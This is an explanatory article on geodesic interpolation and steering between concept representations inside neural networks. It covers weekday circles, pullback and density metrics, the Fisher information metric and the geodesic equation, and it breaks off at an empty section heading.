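# Geodesic interpolation between concept representations in neural networks

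## What does it mean to move from one concept to another inside a network?

Geodesic interpolation is a method for moving between two points in a curved space along the shortest route within that space. An airliner from London to Tokyo follows such a route over the Earth's surface, since a straight line would pass through the ground. Researchers apply the method to concepts inside neural networks. A network represents a concept such as "Monday" as a point, or a small cloud of points, in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers can draw a path from one concept to another and observe what the network does at each place along it. The choice of path matters because some concepts lie along curves, and a straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve.

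### Activations, centroids and steering

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called an activation for each token (a word or piece of a word). Most studies of language models take activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. A list of 3,000 numbers is a point in a 3,000-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space, so activations can be near to one another or far apart. Image models also have latent spaces. For example, an autoencoder compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it, and its latent space is the space of these codes.

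A single activation encodes far more than one concept. At the end of the question "What is two days after Monday?", it contains information about Wednesday and about the wording of the question. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, group prompts by their answer, so that "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" are in the same group. They then average the activations in each group, which removes much of the information unrelated to the answer. The mean for the Wednesday group is the concept centroid for Wednesday, and the seven possible answers give seven centroids. Because a centroid is an average, there may be no prompt that produces exactly that vector.

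Steering changes an activation in the middle of a run and leaves the model's weights alone; the remaining layers then process the altered vector as if it were their own. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the common recipe, which is to average the activations of two contrasting groups of examples and add the difference between the averages. The technique needs little data. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early statement of it, gets by with as few as two samples. In symbols, let $h_0$ be the centroid for Monday and $h_1$ the centroid for Thursday. Adding a fraction $t$ of the difference to the first gives

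$$h_0 + t\,(h_1 - h_0) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1,$$

and as $t$ runs from 0 to 1 this traces a straight line. Each value of $t$ at which a researcher stops to look is a waypoint. At $t = 1$ the activation is at the Thursday centroid, and any other path to Thursday would end there as well, so a dispute about paths can only be a dispute about the waypoints in between.

### Concepts as directions

The straight line is the default path between concepts because networks may represent concepts as directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. In the early 2010s researchers noticed that if you take the word vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result lies near "queen". This suggests that gender is a direction in the space, and that moving along it can take you from any masculine word to its feminine counterpart. If the hypothesis holds, moving further in a concept's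 direction gives more of that concept, and a straight path passes through sensible intermediate amounts. This is easy to believe for something like the sentiment of a film review.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. They fairly complain that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, since any counterexample can be dismissed as a concept the hypothesis doesn't cover. Much of the literature uses the hypothesis to justify linear tools, such as steering vectors, without testing it. Even the word arithmetic was less reliable than its fame suggests. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75%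 on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

The word "linear" is also ambiguous. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research reports from the AI company Anthropic, a note by Chris Olah separates two claims that earlier writing had conflated: that each concept is one-dimensional, and that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A concept that occupies a plane violates the first claim but can still satisfy the second. This matters for paths because the second claim gives no reason to expect the point halfway between two values of the same concept to mean anything. The point halfway from Monday to Thursday, for example, might represent a mixture of the two days, or it might represent a time around Tuesday night.

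### Weekdays on a circle

Olah wrote that note in response to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), in which Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Dictionary vectors that jointly describe one concept should point in similar directions, so Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting clouds of points. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, one group produced the days of the week in order around a circle, another produced the months, and a third produced the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a later and larger open model, had circles for days and months.

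A circle in a picture might be an ornament, so they tested whether the network uses it. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The models got 31 and 29 of the 49 weekday problems right, and 125 and 143 of the 144 month problems. Engels and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to the point

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right),$$

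where $\alpha$ numbers the days. For a prompt about one day they wrote in the circle coordinates of a different day, and they set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of the original day could leak through. In the early layers this small edit shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. That is good evidence that the circle does some work, at least for calendar arithmetic in these two models. It is weaker evidence that circles are common, since the search turned up few other shapes that anyone could interpret, and Engels and colleagues could not say whether the method had missed them or there were few to find.

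Researchers have since found other curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides when to break a line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the 150 centroids form a twisting, roughly helical curve. A linear probe, a simple regression from the activation to the count, predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. This doesn't show that the centroids lie along a straight line, just as height alone tells you which step of a spiral staircase you are on, even though a straight line from one step to another runs through the stairwell.

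*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains why a network that learns from text would arrange days or months in a circle by pointing out that "Monday" appears near "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than near other days. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for simple word-vector models, which learn only from how often words appear together. If the frequency with which two months co-occur, relative to how common each is, depends only on the interval between them, then the coordinates of the month vectors must be sine and cosine waves of the time of year. The slowest wave, one cycle a year, contributes a sine and a cosine of equal size, which together make a circle. Faster and usually weaker waves add ripples in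 further dimensions. Years of history do not wrap around, so they form an open, rippled curve. The proof does not cover large language models, but Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in them too. The circle survived even when they deleted every sentence that mentions two months, which they explain by the fact that the season also affects how months co-occur with many other words. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and recovers the circle of fifths from the names of musical chords.

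### Manifolds, length and geodesics

Such shapes are called manifolds. A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it, and its ambient dimension is the dimension of the space that contains it. A loop of wire has intrinsic dimension 1 and ambient dimension 3. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku also has intrinsic dimension 1, but it twists through a small, six-dimensional part of the residual stream that captures 95% of the variation among the centroids. Researchers assume that a model's natural activations for a concept lie on or near a curve or surface, which they call an activation manifold. They observe a finite number of points and fit a smooth curve through the centroids, so the curve's path between centroids is a guess.

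A concept's representation need not be a curve. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between every two of them, and assume that values and representations match one to one and continuously. It follows that the representation has the same connectedness as the concept. An interval becomes a curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and a set of separate values becomes a set of separate points. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives two examples from models that control robots, with two points for the state of a gripper and an arc for the angle of a wrist. For weekdays, the theory predicts a loop if the concept is "time within the week", but seven points if it is a list of seven names, and in that case it makes no prediction about the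 gaps between them.

To compare paths one needs a notion of length. A metric is a rule that gives the length of a small step at each point of a space. Write a path as $\pi(t)$, a position for each $t$ from 0 to 1, and its velocity as $\dot\pi(t)$. Wurgaft and colleagues use the standard formula

$$L_G(\pi) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}(\pi(t))\,\dot\pi_i(t)\,\dot\pi_j(t)}\;dt,$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the coordinates of the space. The matrix $G$, with entries $G_{ij}$, is the metric, which sets how much a step in each direction counts and may vary from place to place. The square root is the speed under this metric, and the integral adds up that speed along the path. A geodesic is a path that is, at least locally, the shortest between its endpoints. When $G$ is the identity matrix everywhere, the formula gives ordinary length and the geodesics are straight lines. Steering along a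 straight line therefore also assumes a metric, one in which a step counts the same everywhere and in all directions.

A curved path can arise in two ways. One is to keep ordinary length and require the path to stay on the manifold, as with the airliner. The other is to let the path go anywhere but choose $G$ so that steps off the manifold count as longer, for instance by assigning more length to steps through regions where natural activations are rare.

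### From Monday to Thursday

Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, so that neighboring days are 51.4 degrees apart. If Monday is at angle zero, with coordinates (1, 0), then Thursday is three steps on, at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43). The spacing in real models is less even. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports measured gaps of between 44 and 60 degrees in Llama 3.1 8B.

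The straight line between them, the chord, has length $2\sin(77.1^\circ) = 1.95$. Its midpoint is (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. This point is not close to any day, since even the nearest, Tuesday and Wednesday, are each 0.81 away, almost the distance between neighbouring days (0.87).

The arc has length $3 \times 2\pi/7 = 2.69$ and passes exactly through Tuesday a third of the way along and Wednesday two thirds of the way along. The route through Sunday, Saturday and Friday has length 3.59. It is also a geodesic of the circle, since no small change within the circle shortens it, but it is not the shortest path.

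In ordinary length, the chord is shorter than the arc, at 1.95 versus 2.69. The ratio of arc to chord is 1.38. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) measures the same ratio on curves fitted to real activations and calls it tortuosity. If a step off the circle is counted as more than 1.38 times as long as a step on it, the arc becomes the shorter path. For Monday to Tuesday the ratio is only 1.03, so the choice of path hardly matters. *PersonaManifold* (2026) similarly shows that, for personalities a model can adopt, straight and geodesic paths almost coincide where the manifold is nearly flat.

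The chord from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, although the example is usually told as though it skipped them. The nearest day is Monday for the first 36% of the chord, Tuesday for the next 14%, Wednesday for another 14%, and Thursday for the rest. On the arc, the two middle days each take up a third of the path. A network that used only the angle and ignored the distance from the centre would therefore still go through all four days in order on the chord, but with less of the path spent on the middle two. When Engels and colleagues placed Mistral 7B's activation at many positions inside and outside the weekday circle, the pattern of answers suggested that the angle encodes the day. The geometry alone therefore does not settle whether the straight line fails. That depends on what the later layers do with a point near the middle, and one has to run the model to find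 out.

### What the paths are for

The length of a path along the manifold may reflect how far apart two values of a concept are, and Modell and colleagues give a condition under which it must. They scale every representation to length 1 and suppose that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two representations is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between the values. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between the representations is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which for a small step is about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$. Each small step on the manifold is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the corresponding step in the concept, and adding up the steps gives the same ratio for the whole path. Because the argument uses only small steps along the manifold, it needs the assumption only for nearby values and does not apply to chords, which leave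 the manifold.

Modell and colleagues tested the prediction on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3, which represent whole passages of text as vectors. After they reduced the embeddings to a few leading dimensions, the estimated path lengths between dates of the year correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them. Years in GPT-2 lay along their curve in nearly perfect order, but recent years were spaced further apart. When the researchers measured time on a logarithmic scale, counting back from 2019, the correlation rose to 0.99. They adopted that scale after an even one had failed, so the 0.99 is better read as a description of GPT-2 than as a successful prediction.

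Researchers can also inspect the outputs along a path by inserting a point from the path into the network and running the remaining layers. The output is a picture in an image model and a set of probabilities over possible answers in a language model. Those probabilities can show whether the model passes through Tuesday on the way from Monday to Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues did this with a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Along the fitted curve, the car climbed the hill smoothly, but halfway along the straight line it was a blur.

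The most ambitious use of steering along a path is to test whether geometry causes behaviour. A network can contain a shape without using it. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that in the open model OLMo-2-7B, numbers and months take on their geometric arrangement early in training, but the model learns to count through them only much later. This is expected if the statistics of text are enough to produce a circle, as Karkada and colleagues argue. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a representation has formed from whether the network uses it, and only an intervention can establish the latter. Engels and colleagues intervened by moving an activation from one day to another, between places where natural activations already occur. Steering along a path also puts activations in the gaps between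 those places. Wurgaft and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 8B, following the curve through the gaps produces orderly answers, while following a straight line makes the answers jump. However, Gupta and colleagues find that the same model treats the weekdays more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous ring.

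## How is distance defined in a curved latent space?

The matrix $G$ in the length formula determines which path is shortest. After the identity matrix, the simplest choice is another matrix that is the same everywhere. Gruffaz and Sassen (2025), in *Riemannian Metric Learning*, a review of the field, explain that the shortest paths are then still straight. Any such matrix factors as $G = L^\top L$, so using it is the same as applying the linear map $L$ to the space and then measuring Euclidean distance, and a linear map sends straight lines to straight lines. For a path to bend, $G$ has to vary from place to place. Researchers have derived a varying $G$ from a decoder, from the density of the data and from a network's outputs.

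### Pulling distance back through a decoder

Suppose a decoder $f$ turns a latent code $z$ into a picture. A small step $\Delta z$ changes the picture, and the size of that change can serve as the length of the step. Pouplin, Eklund and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry*, derive the metric from a first-order approximation:

$$\|f(z+\Delta z) - f(z)\|^2 \approx \|J(z)\,\Delta z\|^2 = \Delta z^\top J(z)^\top J(z)\,\Delta z.$$

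Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. The metric is therefore $G = J^\top J$, called the pullback metric because it uses distances between pictures to define distances between their codes.

A map of the Earth is a familiar example, with longitude and latitude as the latent code and the place on the globe as the decoded output. On a globe of radius 1, $J^\top J$ is diagonal, with entries $\cos^2(\text{latitude})$ for steps east and 1 for steps north, so a degree of longitude at 60° north is half as long as at the equator. Between two places at 60° north that are 90 degrees of longitude apart, the straight line on the map follows the parallel and is about 5,000 km long on the Earth, while the geodesic bends towards the pole and is about 4,600 km.

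*Metrics for Probabilistic Geometries* (Tosi, Hauberg and colleagues, 2014) used such a metric to interpolate in Gaussian process latent variable models, which treat the decoder as a random function. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) extended the idea to variational autoencoders, neural networks whose decoder outputs an average value and an uncertainty for each pixel. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) applied it to pictures of faces and house numbers, and found so little curvature that straight lines were close to geodesics.

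### Gaps in the data

The plain formula $J^\top J$ can fail badly where there are no data. Suppose the codes of the training pictures form a ring with an empty middle. Training doesn't constrain the decoder in the middle, and some decoders produce the same average output throughout such a gap. The Jacobian is then close to zero, which makes paths through the gap the shortest, when the metric should make them long.

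The remedy is to count the decoder's uncertainty as part of its output. Write the decoded picture as $\mu(z) + \sigma(z)\,\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the average picture, $\sigma$ the uncertainty of each pixel and $\varepsilon$ random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The Jacobian is then random too. When one averages $J^\top J$ over the noise, the cross terms cancel and two terms remain:

$$\mathbb{E}[J^\top J] = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma.$$

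The second term is large where the uncertainty changes quickly, which should happen when a path leaves the data. *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (2018) shows that, for Gaussian process decoders, the averaged metric agrees with the ordinary pullback metric near the data. In the paper's illustration, the geodesics follow nearly circular arcs.

The metric then depends on a good estimate of $\sigma$, and a neural network's estimate far from its training data is more or less arbitrary. Arvanitidis and colleagues found that the usual decoders estimate $\sigma$ poorly. They replaced the part of the network that outputs it with a sum of bumps centred near the training codes, which forces the uncertainty to rise with distance from them. This works less well as the latent space grows. *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric* (Arvanitidis, Georgiev and Schölkopf, 2021) reports tests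 with up to ten latent dimensions in which some training codes lay far from every bump, so the metric was huge where it should have been small. The solver for shortest paths failed in more than a quarter of cases.

A geodesic of the averaged metric is not the path with the smallest average length, because length involves a square root and the average of a square root is not the square root of the average. Pouplin and colleagues therefore define a second metric from the average length itself. The squared speeds under the two metrics differ by the variance of the speed, so the averaged metric adds a penalty for uncertain regions. The relative difference shrinks in proportion to $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of output dimensions, so it hardly matters for a picture with thousands of pixels. Their results assume that the decoder is a smooth random function, and they note that a variational autoencoder's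 decoder is not.

### Making empty regions expensive

If the aim is to keep paths near the data, one can do so directly and leave the decoder out. A density metric multiplies the identity matrix by a number that is small where data are common and large where they are rare. In a latent space of dimension $d$ with estimated density $\nu(z)$, Arvanitidis, Georgiev and Schölkopf use

$$G(z) = \big(\alpha\,\nu(z) + \beta\big)^{-2/d}\, I.$$

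The constant $\alpha$ sets how much a high density shortens distances, and $\beta$ keeps distances finite where the density is zero. This scaling depends only on location, not direction.

A small example shows how this bends a path. Let a step cost 5 per unit of length inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin, where there are no data, and 1 per unit outside it. (Since length is the square root of the quadratic form, this means $G = 25\,I$ inside and $G = I$ outside.) The straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) runs for one unit outside the disc, two units inside and one more outside, and costs $1 + 10 + 1 = 12$. The alternative is to go round. A line from (−2, 0) that just touches the disc has length $\sqrt{2^2 - 1^2} = 1.73$. It meets the disc 60 degrees round from the nearest point, as does its mirror image from the other side, which leaves 60 degrees of the rim between them, an arc of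 length $\pi/3 = 1.05$. The way round therefore costs

$$2\sqrt{3} + \pi/3 \approx 4.51.$$

The matching route below the disc is equally long, so there are two shortest paths. The straight line would be shortest only if a step inside the disc counted as less than about 1.26 times as long as a step outside. Which path is shortest can therefore depend on how sharply the length of a step increases.

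Wurgaft and colleagues define a density metric for activations with a different exponent:

$$G_E(h) = \big(\alpha\, e^{-E(h)} + \beta\big)^{-1} I,$$

where $e^{-E(h)}$ is proportional to the density of natural activations at $h$. In two dimensions the formulas are the same, but in many dimensions they are far apart. Suppose the density falls by a factor of a million and $\beta$ is negligible. Under $G_E$ a step becomes 1,000 times as long. In a 64-dimensional space, the size to which Wurgaft and colleagues reduce their activations, the exponent $-2/d$ would make it only 1.24 times as long. Densities in 64 dimensions vary by much more than a factor of a million, so the smaller exponent isn't necessarily too weak. But there is no neutral way to turn density into distance, and the choice affects how far a path will go to avoid a gap.

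Density metrics are easy to compute. Arvanitidis, Georgiev and Schölkopf fitted clusters to handwritten digits in 10 minutes with a density metric and in two hours with the decoder pullback. They also describe a case where the density metric misleads. They trained an autoencoder on points from a wavy surface with an extra ball of noisy points in the centre. The ball raised both the density and the decoder's uncertainty there, so the density metric drew paths towards it while the pullback metric pushed them away. High density means only that many examples landed in a region, which for a language model depends partly on which prompts the researcher collected.

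### Distances between output distributions

A language model's remaining layers turn an activation into probabilities for the next token, although the model has no decoder that turns activations back into text. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, argue that distance should be measured between these output distributions, since two activations that lead to the same distribution are equivalent in behaviour, however far apart they lie.

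To use this idea one needs a distance between probability distributions. Wurgaft and colleagues use the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\big\|\sqrt p - \sqrt q\,\big\|,$$

where $\sqrt p$ is the list of square roots of the probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The square root makes changes in small probabilities count for more. With two possible answers, moving the first from 50% to 51% is a Hellinger distance of 0.007, while moving it from 0% to 1% is a distance of 0.071, ten times as much. Ordinary distance would treat the two changes as equal. Since probabilities sum to 1, the squares of the entries of $\sqrt p$ also sum to 1, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1.

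For small steps, Hellinger distance is the same thing as the Fisher information metric, up to a constant. If a probability $p_i$ changes by $dp_i$, its square root changes by $dp_i/(2\sqrt{p_i})$, and therefore

$$d_H^2 = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \frac{(dp_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

The sum is the squared length of the step in the Fisher metric. A constant factor does not change which path is shortest, so the two metrics have the same geodesics. Half of this sum approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another.

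The Fisher metric is also arguably a more natural choice than the alternatives. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, appeals to Chentsov's theorem, which states that it is the only metric on probability distributions, up to scale, that is unchanged by transformations that preserve statistical information. For example, suppose a model splits the probability $p$ of "Monday" between two spellings in a fixed ratio $a$ to $1-a$, which neither adds nor removes information. The word's contribution to the squared Fisher distance, $(dp)^2/p$, becomes $a\,(dp)^2/p + (1-a)\,(dp)^2/p$, which equals the original. Its contribution to the ordinary squared distance, $(dp)^2$, becomes $\big(a^2 + (1-a)^2\big)(dp)^2$, which is half the original when the split is even.

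### Pulling output distances back to activations

The output metric measures a step in activation space by the length of the change it causes in the output distribution. It is the pullback $J_F^\top g_y J_F$, where $F$ maps an activation to the output distribution, $J_F$ is the Jacobian of $F$, and $g_y$ is the metric chosen for outputs.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, write this out for a language model as $G = J^\top H J$. The matrix $J$ describes how the final layer's activation responds to a change at the layer where the researcher intervenes. Each token has a vector whose product with the final activation gives the token's score, and $H$ is the covariance of those vectors under the model's current prediction. For a small change $\delta h$,

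$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h.$$

Every quantity comes from the model itself, so nothing has to be fitted to data. The approximation is accurate for small steps. Picozzi compared it with the measured divergence in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, across 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

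Larger steps are harder to measure, because $G$ changes along the way. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, tested whether adding up the local lengths still predicts how much the output changes. They took 200 messages to an imaginary bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by changing a single token. They then measured the distance between versions at the model's input and compared it with the difference between the model's output distributions. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ordinary distance had an average rank correlation of 0.21 with the change in output. The Fisher pullback, added up along the straight line between two versions, reached 0.84. They also tried pulling back ordinary distance and angle between the probability vectors, and the Fisher version did better in all but one comparison. Some of this success is to be expected, since the metric is derived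 from the same outputs it is used to predict. Still, a straight line between two tokens passes through inputs that correspond to no token, and it was not obvious that distances measured there would be informative.

The output metric $G$ is far from flat. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that it differed from the closest multiple of the identity by more than 97% at every layer they studied. Its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, was between 2% and 17% of the 768 available. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% of 4,096 at the early and middle layers, or about eight directions. They used the metric to choose steering directions that change verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", with little effect on other predictions. When they replaced $G$ with the identity without changing the rest of the procedure, the unwanted change was larger by a median factor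 of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. In the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models, where $G$ weights directions more evenly, using it no longer gave a significant advantage.

### Directions that cost nothing

When only a few outputs are of interest, most directions have zero length. Seven weekday probabilities that sum to 1 have six degrees of freedom, or seven if, like Wurgaft and colleagues, we add an eighth class for all other tokens. The matrix $J_F^\top g_y J_F$ then has rank at most seven. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 residual-stream dimensions, so at any activation there are at least 4,089 independent directions in which a small step leaves the weekday probabilities unchanged and therefore has zero length.

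This breaks the idea of a shortest path. A path could wander any distance in those silent directions at no cost, so long as they stayed silent, and infinitely many paths would tie for shortest. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity:

$$G_F(h) = J_F(h)^\top\, g_y\, J_F(h) + \epsilon I.$$

Oozeer and colleagues rightly insist that this term is part of the metric and not a numerical convenience. With it, a unit step in any silent direction has length $\sqrt\epsilon$, so among paths that produce the same sequence of outputs, the shortest is the one with the least unnecessary movement.

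Steps in silent directions are still short. Suppose a unit step has length 1 in a direction that changes the output and length 0 in a silent direction. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, these lengths become 1.005 and 0.1, so ten units of silent movement are about as long as one unit of movement that affects the output. An output metric therefore does little to keep a path near natural activations if the outputs do not change when it leaves. Directions with small eigenvalues add little length, so a path can leave the activation manifold along them with little penalty. Oozeer and colleagues write the opposite in their glossary, that a pullback metric heavily penalizes leaving the manifold because the directions off it have small or zero eigenvalues. Silent directions still can't be ignored because, as Cavanagh and colleagues point out, a direction that has no effect at one point may have an effect further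 along.

### Steering as a choice of metric

Wurgaft and colleagues use these metrics to describe different kinds of steering in one framework. Linear steering corresponds exactly to the geodesic under the metric $G_I = I$.

Their manifold steering follows the curve fitted through the centroids. If $s(u)$ is the point on the curve at coordinate $u$, the path from $u_0$ to $u_1$ is

$$\pi(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big).$$

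On the weekday circle, $u$ is the angle, which changes at a steady rate along the path. Wurgaft and colleagues describe such paths as geodesics of the density metric $G_E$, but this is only approximately true. The density has to fall off steeply enough to make the path around the circle shorter under $G_E$ than the path across it. Even then, the shortest path can cut corners inside the cloud of activations. Oozeer and colleagues offer a tidier description, in which the fitted curve has its own pullback metric $J_s^\top J_s$. This metric is ordinary length measured along the curve, so paths cannot leave the curve.

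Pullback steering, introduced by Wurgaft and colleagues, corresponds to $G_F$. They choose a path in output space and search for activations that produce it. They define $g_y$ only on the curve that they fitted to the model's natural outputs, and measure length along that curve, so the path from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. A metric on the space of all output distributions would favour a direct fade from Monday to Thursday. Suppose that the model is almost certain of its answer at each weekday centroid. The square-root vectors for different days are then at right angles on the sphere. The shortest route from Monday to Thursday over the whole sphere is a quarter turn through mixtures of the two days, with 50% each in the middle, while the route through Tuesday and Wednesday takes three quarter turns. Oozeer and colleagues write $G_F$ for the whole output space,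 which is a different metric, and then approximate it with a metric learned from output distances.

### Distances that do not depend on coordinates

Another weakness of ordinary distance between activations is that it depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If we apply an invertible linear map to a hidden layer's activations and undo it in the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, but the distances between its activations can change. Distances between outputs, and the pullback distances derived from them, stay the same.

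Density metrics depend on the choice of coordinates, because they multiply an identity matrix defined in particular coordinates. Strictly, the output metric does too once it includes $\epsilon I$. Picozzi tested a steering step that uses a regularised metric of this kind. The step's direction stayed the same to within one part in a trillion when he transformed the regularising matrix along with the coordinates, but it changed substantially when he reset the matrix to the identity in the new coordinates.

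Picozzi also tested whether the same pairs of texts are close or far apart in ten language models, including some that are not transformers. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for Fisher distances between output distributions and 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle layers. The output correlation is partly expected, since the models all learn to predict similar text. The activation correlation is rather high for distances that could in principle be arbitrary, which suggests that training favours some coordinates over others.

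*Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy et al., 2025) proves that a decoder's pullback distances are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them even though they do not determine the codes. Suppose two trained decoders $f_a$ and $f_b$ produce the same set of pictures with the same probabilities. For each code $z$ in the first model, the code $f_b^{-1}(f_a(z))$ in the second gives the same picture. A curve of codes in one model thus corresponds to a curve in the other that decodes to the same sequence of pictures, so the two curves have the same pullback length. The proof needs decoders that never give two codes the same picture, which an ordinary variational autoencoder does not guarantee. The paper also proves that ordinary latent distance is identifiable only if the decoder's surface has no curvature.

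They tested this by training 30 models from different random starts and measuring the distance between the same 100 pairs of test pictures in each. Geodesic distances varied less from model to model than straight-line distances, both for handwritten digits, where the decoder met the assumptions ($t = -8.64$), and for faces, where it might not have ($t = -22.33$). The reported p-values are 1.00 because the test took "geodesic distances vary less" as its null hypothesis. For faces, the pictures along the geodesic and the straight line looked almost the same, so using the geodesic made the distance more reliable without visibly improving the path. The theorem also takes the distance between pictures as given, and a different choice would give different latent distances.

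Stable distances make it possible to compare networks with unrelated coordinates. Researchers pick a few hundred reference examples, called anchors, describe every other example by its distances to them, and compare the networks through these lists of distances. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) uses pullback distances for the lists, where earlier work used cosine similarity. It approximates geodesic distance by taking points along the straight line between two codes, decoding each one, and adding up the changes in output. On 100 pictures, this approximation ranked distances almost exactly as full geodesics did, with a rank correlation of 0.99 for handwritten digits and 1.00 for small photographs. With a few anchors, it also matched examples almost perfectly across autoencoders that differed only in their random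 initialization.

Yu and colleagues also ran a harder test on large image-recognition models. They took each picture's representation in one model, searched for the same picture among another model's representations, and scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right picture always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Distance to anchors | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB (birds) | SVHN (house numbers) |
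|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.129 | 0.166 | 0.221 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| Pullback from a classifier | 0.047 | 0.112 | 0.412 | 0.280 | 0.025 |
| Pullback from a network trained to tell individual pictures apart | 0.387 | 0.445 | 0.566 | 0.523 | 0.314 |

Pulling distances back from a classifier did worse than cosine similarity on three of the five collections. A likely reason is that a classifier with ten classes gives nearly the same output for every picture of a cat, so its pullback metric puts all cats close together and cannot pick out a particular one. The classifier's metric did well when the task was instead to name the class by applying a decoder trained on one model to the representations of another. Its accuracy on house numbers was 59%, compared with 38% for cosine similarity.

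## How is the shortest path computed?

A metric determines which path is shortest, but the path still has to be computed. Exact formulas exist only for simple spaces such as spheres, so researchers have to find the path numerically when the metric is derived from a neural network.

### The geodesic equation

A geodesic has no acceleration within its space. It resembles the track of a car whose driver holds the wheel straight, so that it turns only where the ground itself curves. In coordinates this condition is

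$$\ddot\pi_k + \sum_{i,j}\Gamma^k_{ij}(\pi)\,\dot\pi_i\,\dot\pi_j = 0, \qquad \pi(0)=a,\quad \pi(1)=b,$$

with one equation for each coordinate $k$. The numbers $\Gamma^k_{ij}$, called Christoffel symbols, combine the inverse of $G$ with its rates of change. In $d$ dimensions there are $d^2(d+1)/2$ of them, which is 6 in two dimensions, 133,120 in 64, and about 34 billion in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream. A pullback metric already contains the network's first derivatives, so its Christoffel symbols require second derivatives.

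In interpolation we know the two endpoints of the path, so this is a boundary-value problem. A standard solver could follow the equation forward from the starting point, but it would also need the initial velocity, which we don't know. One approach, called shooting, is to guess that velocity, follow the equation, measure how far from $b$ the path lands, and correct the guess. The guess consists of $d$ numbers, and a small error in it can become large by the end of the path. Rygaard and Hauberg (2025), in *GEORCE*, point out that such solvers may fail to converge from a poor first guess and scale badly with dimension.

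### A chain of waypoints

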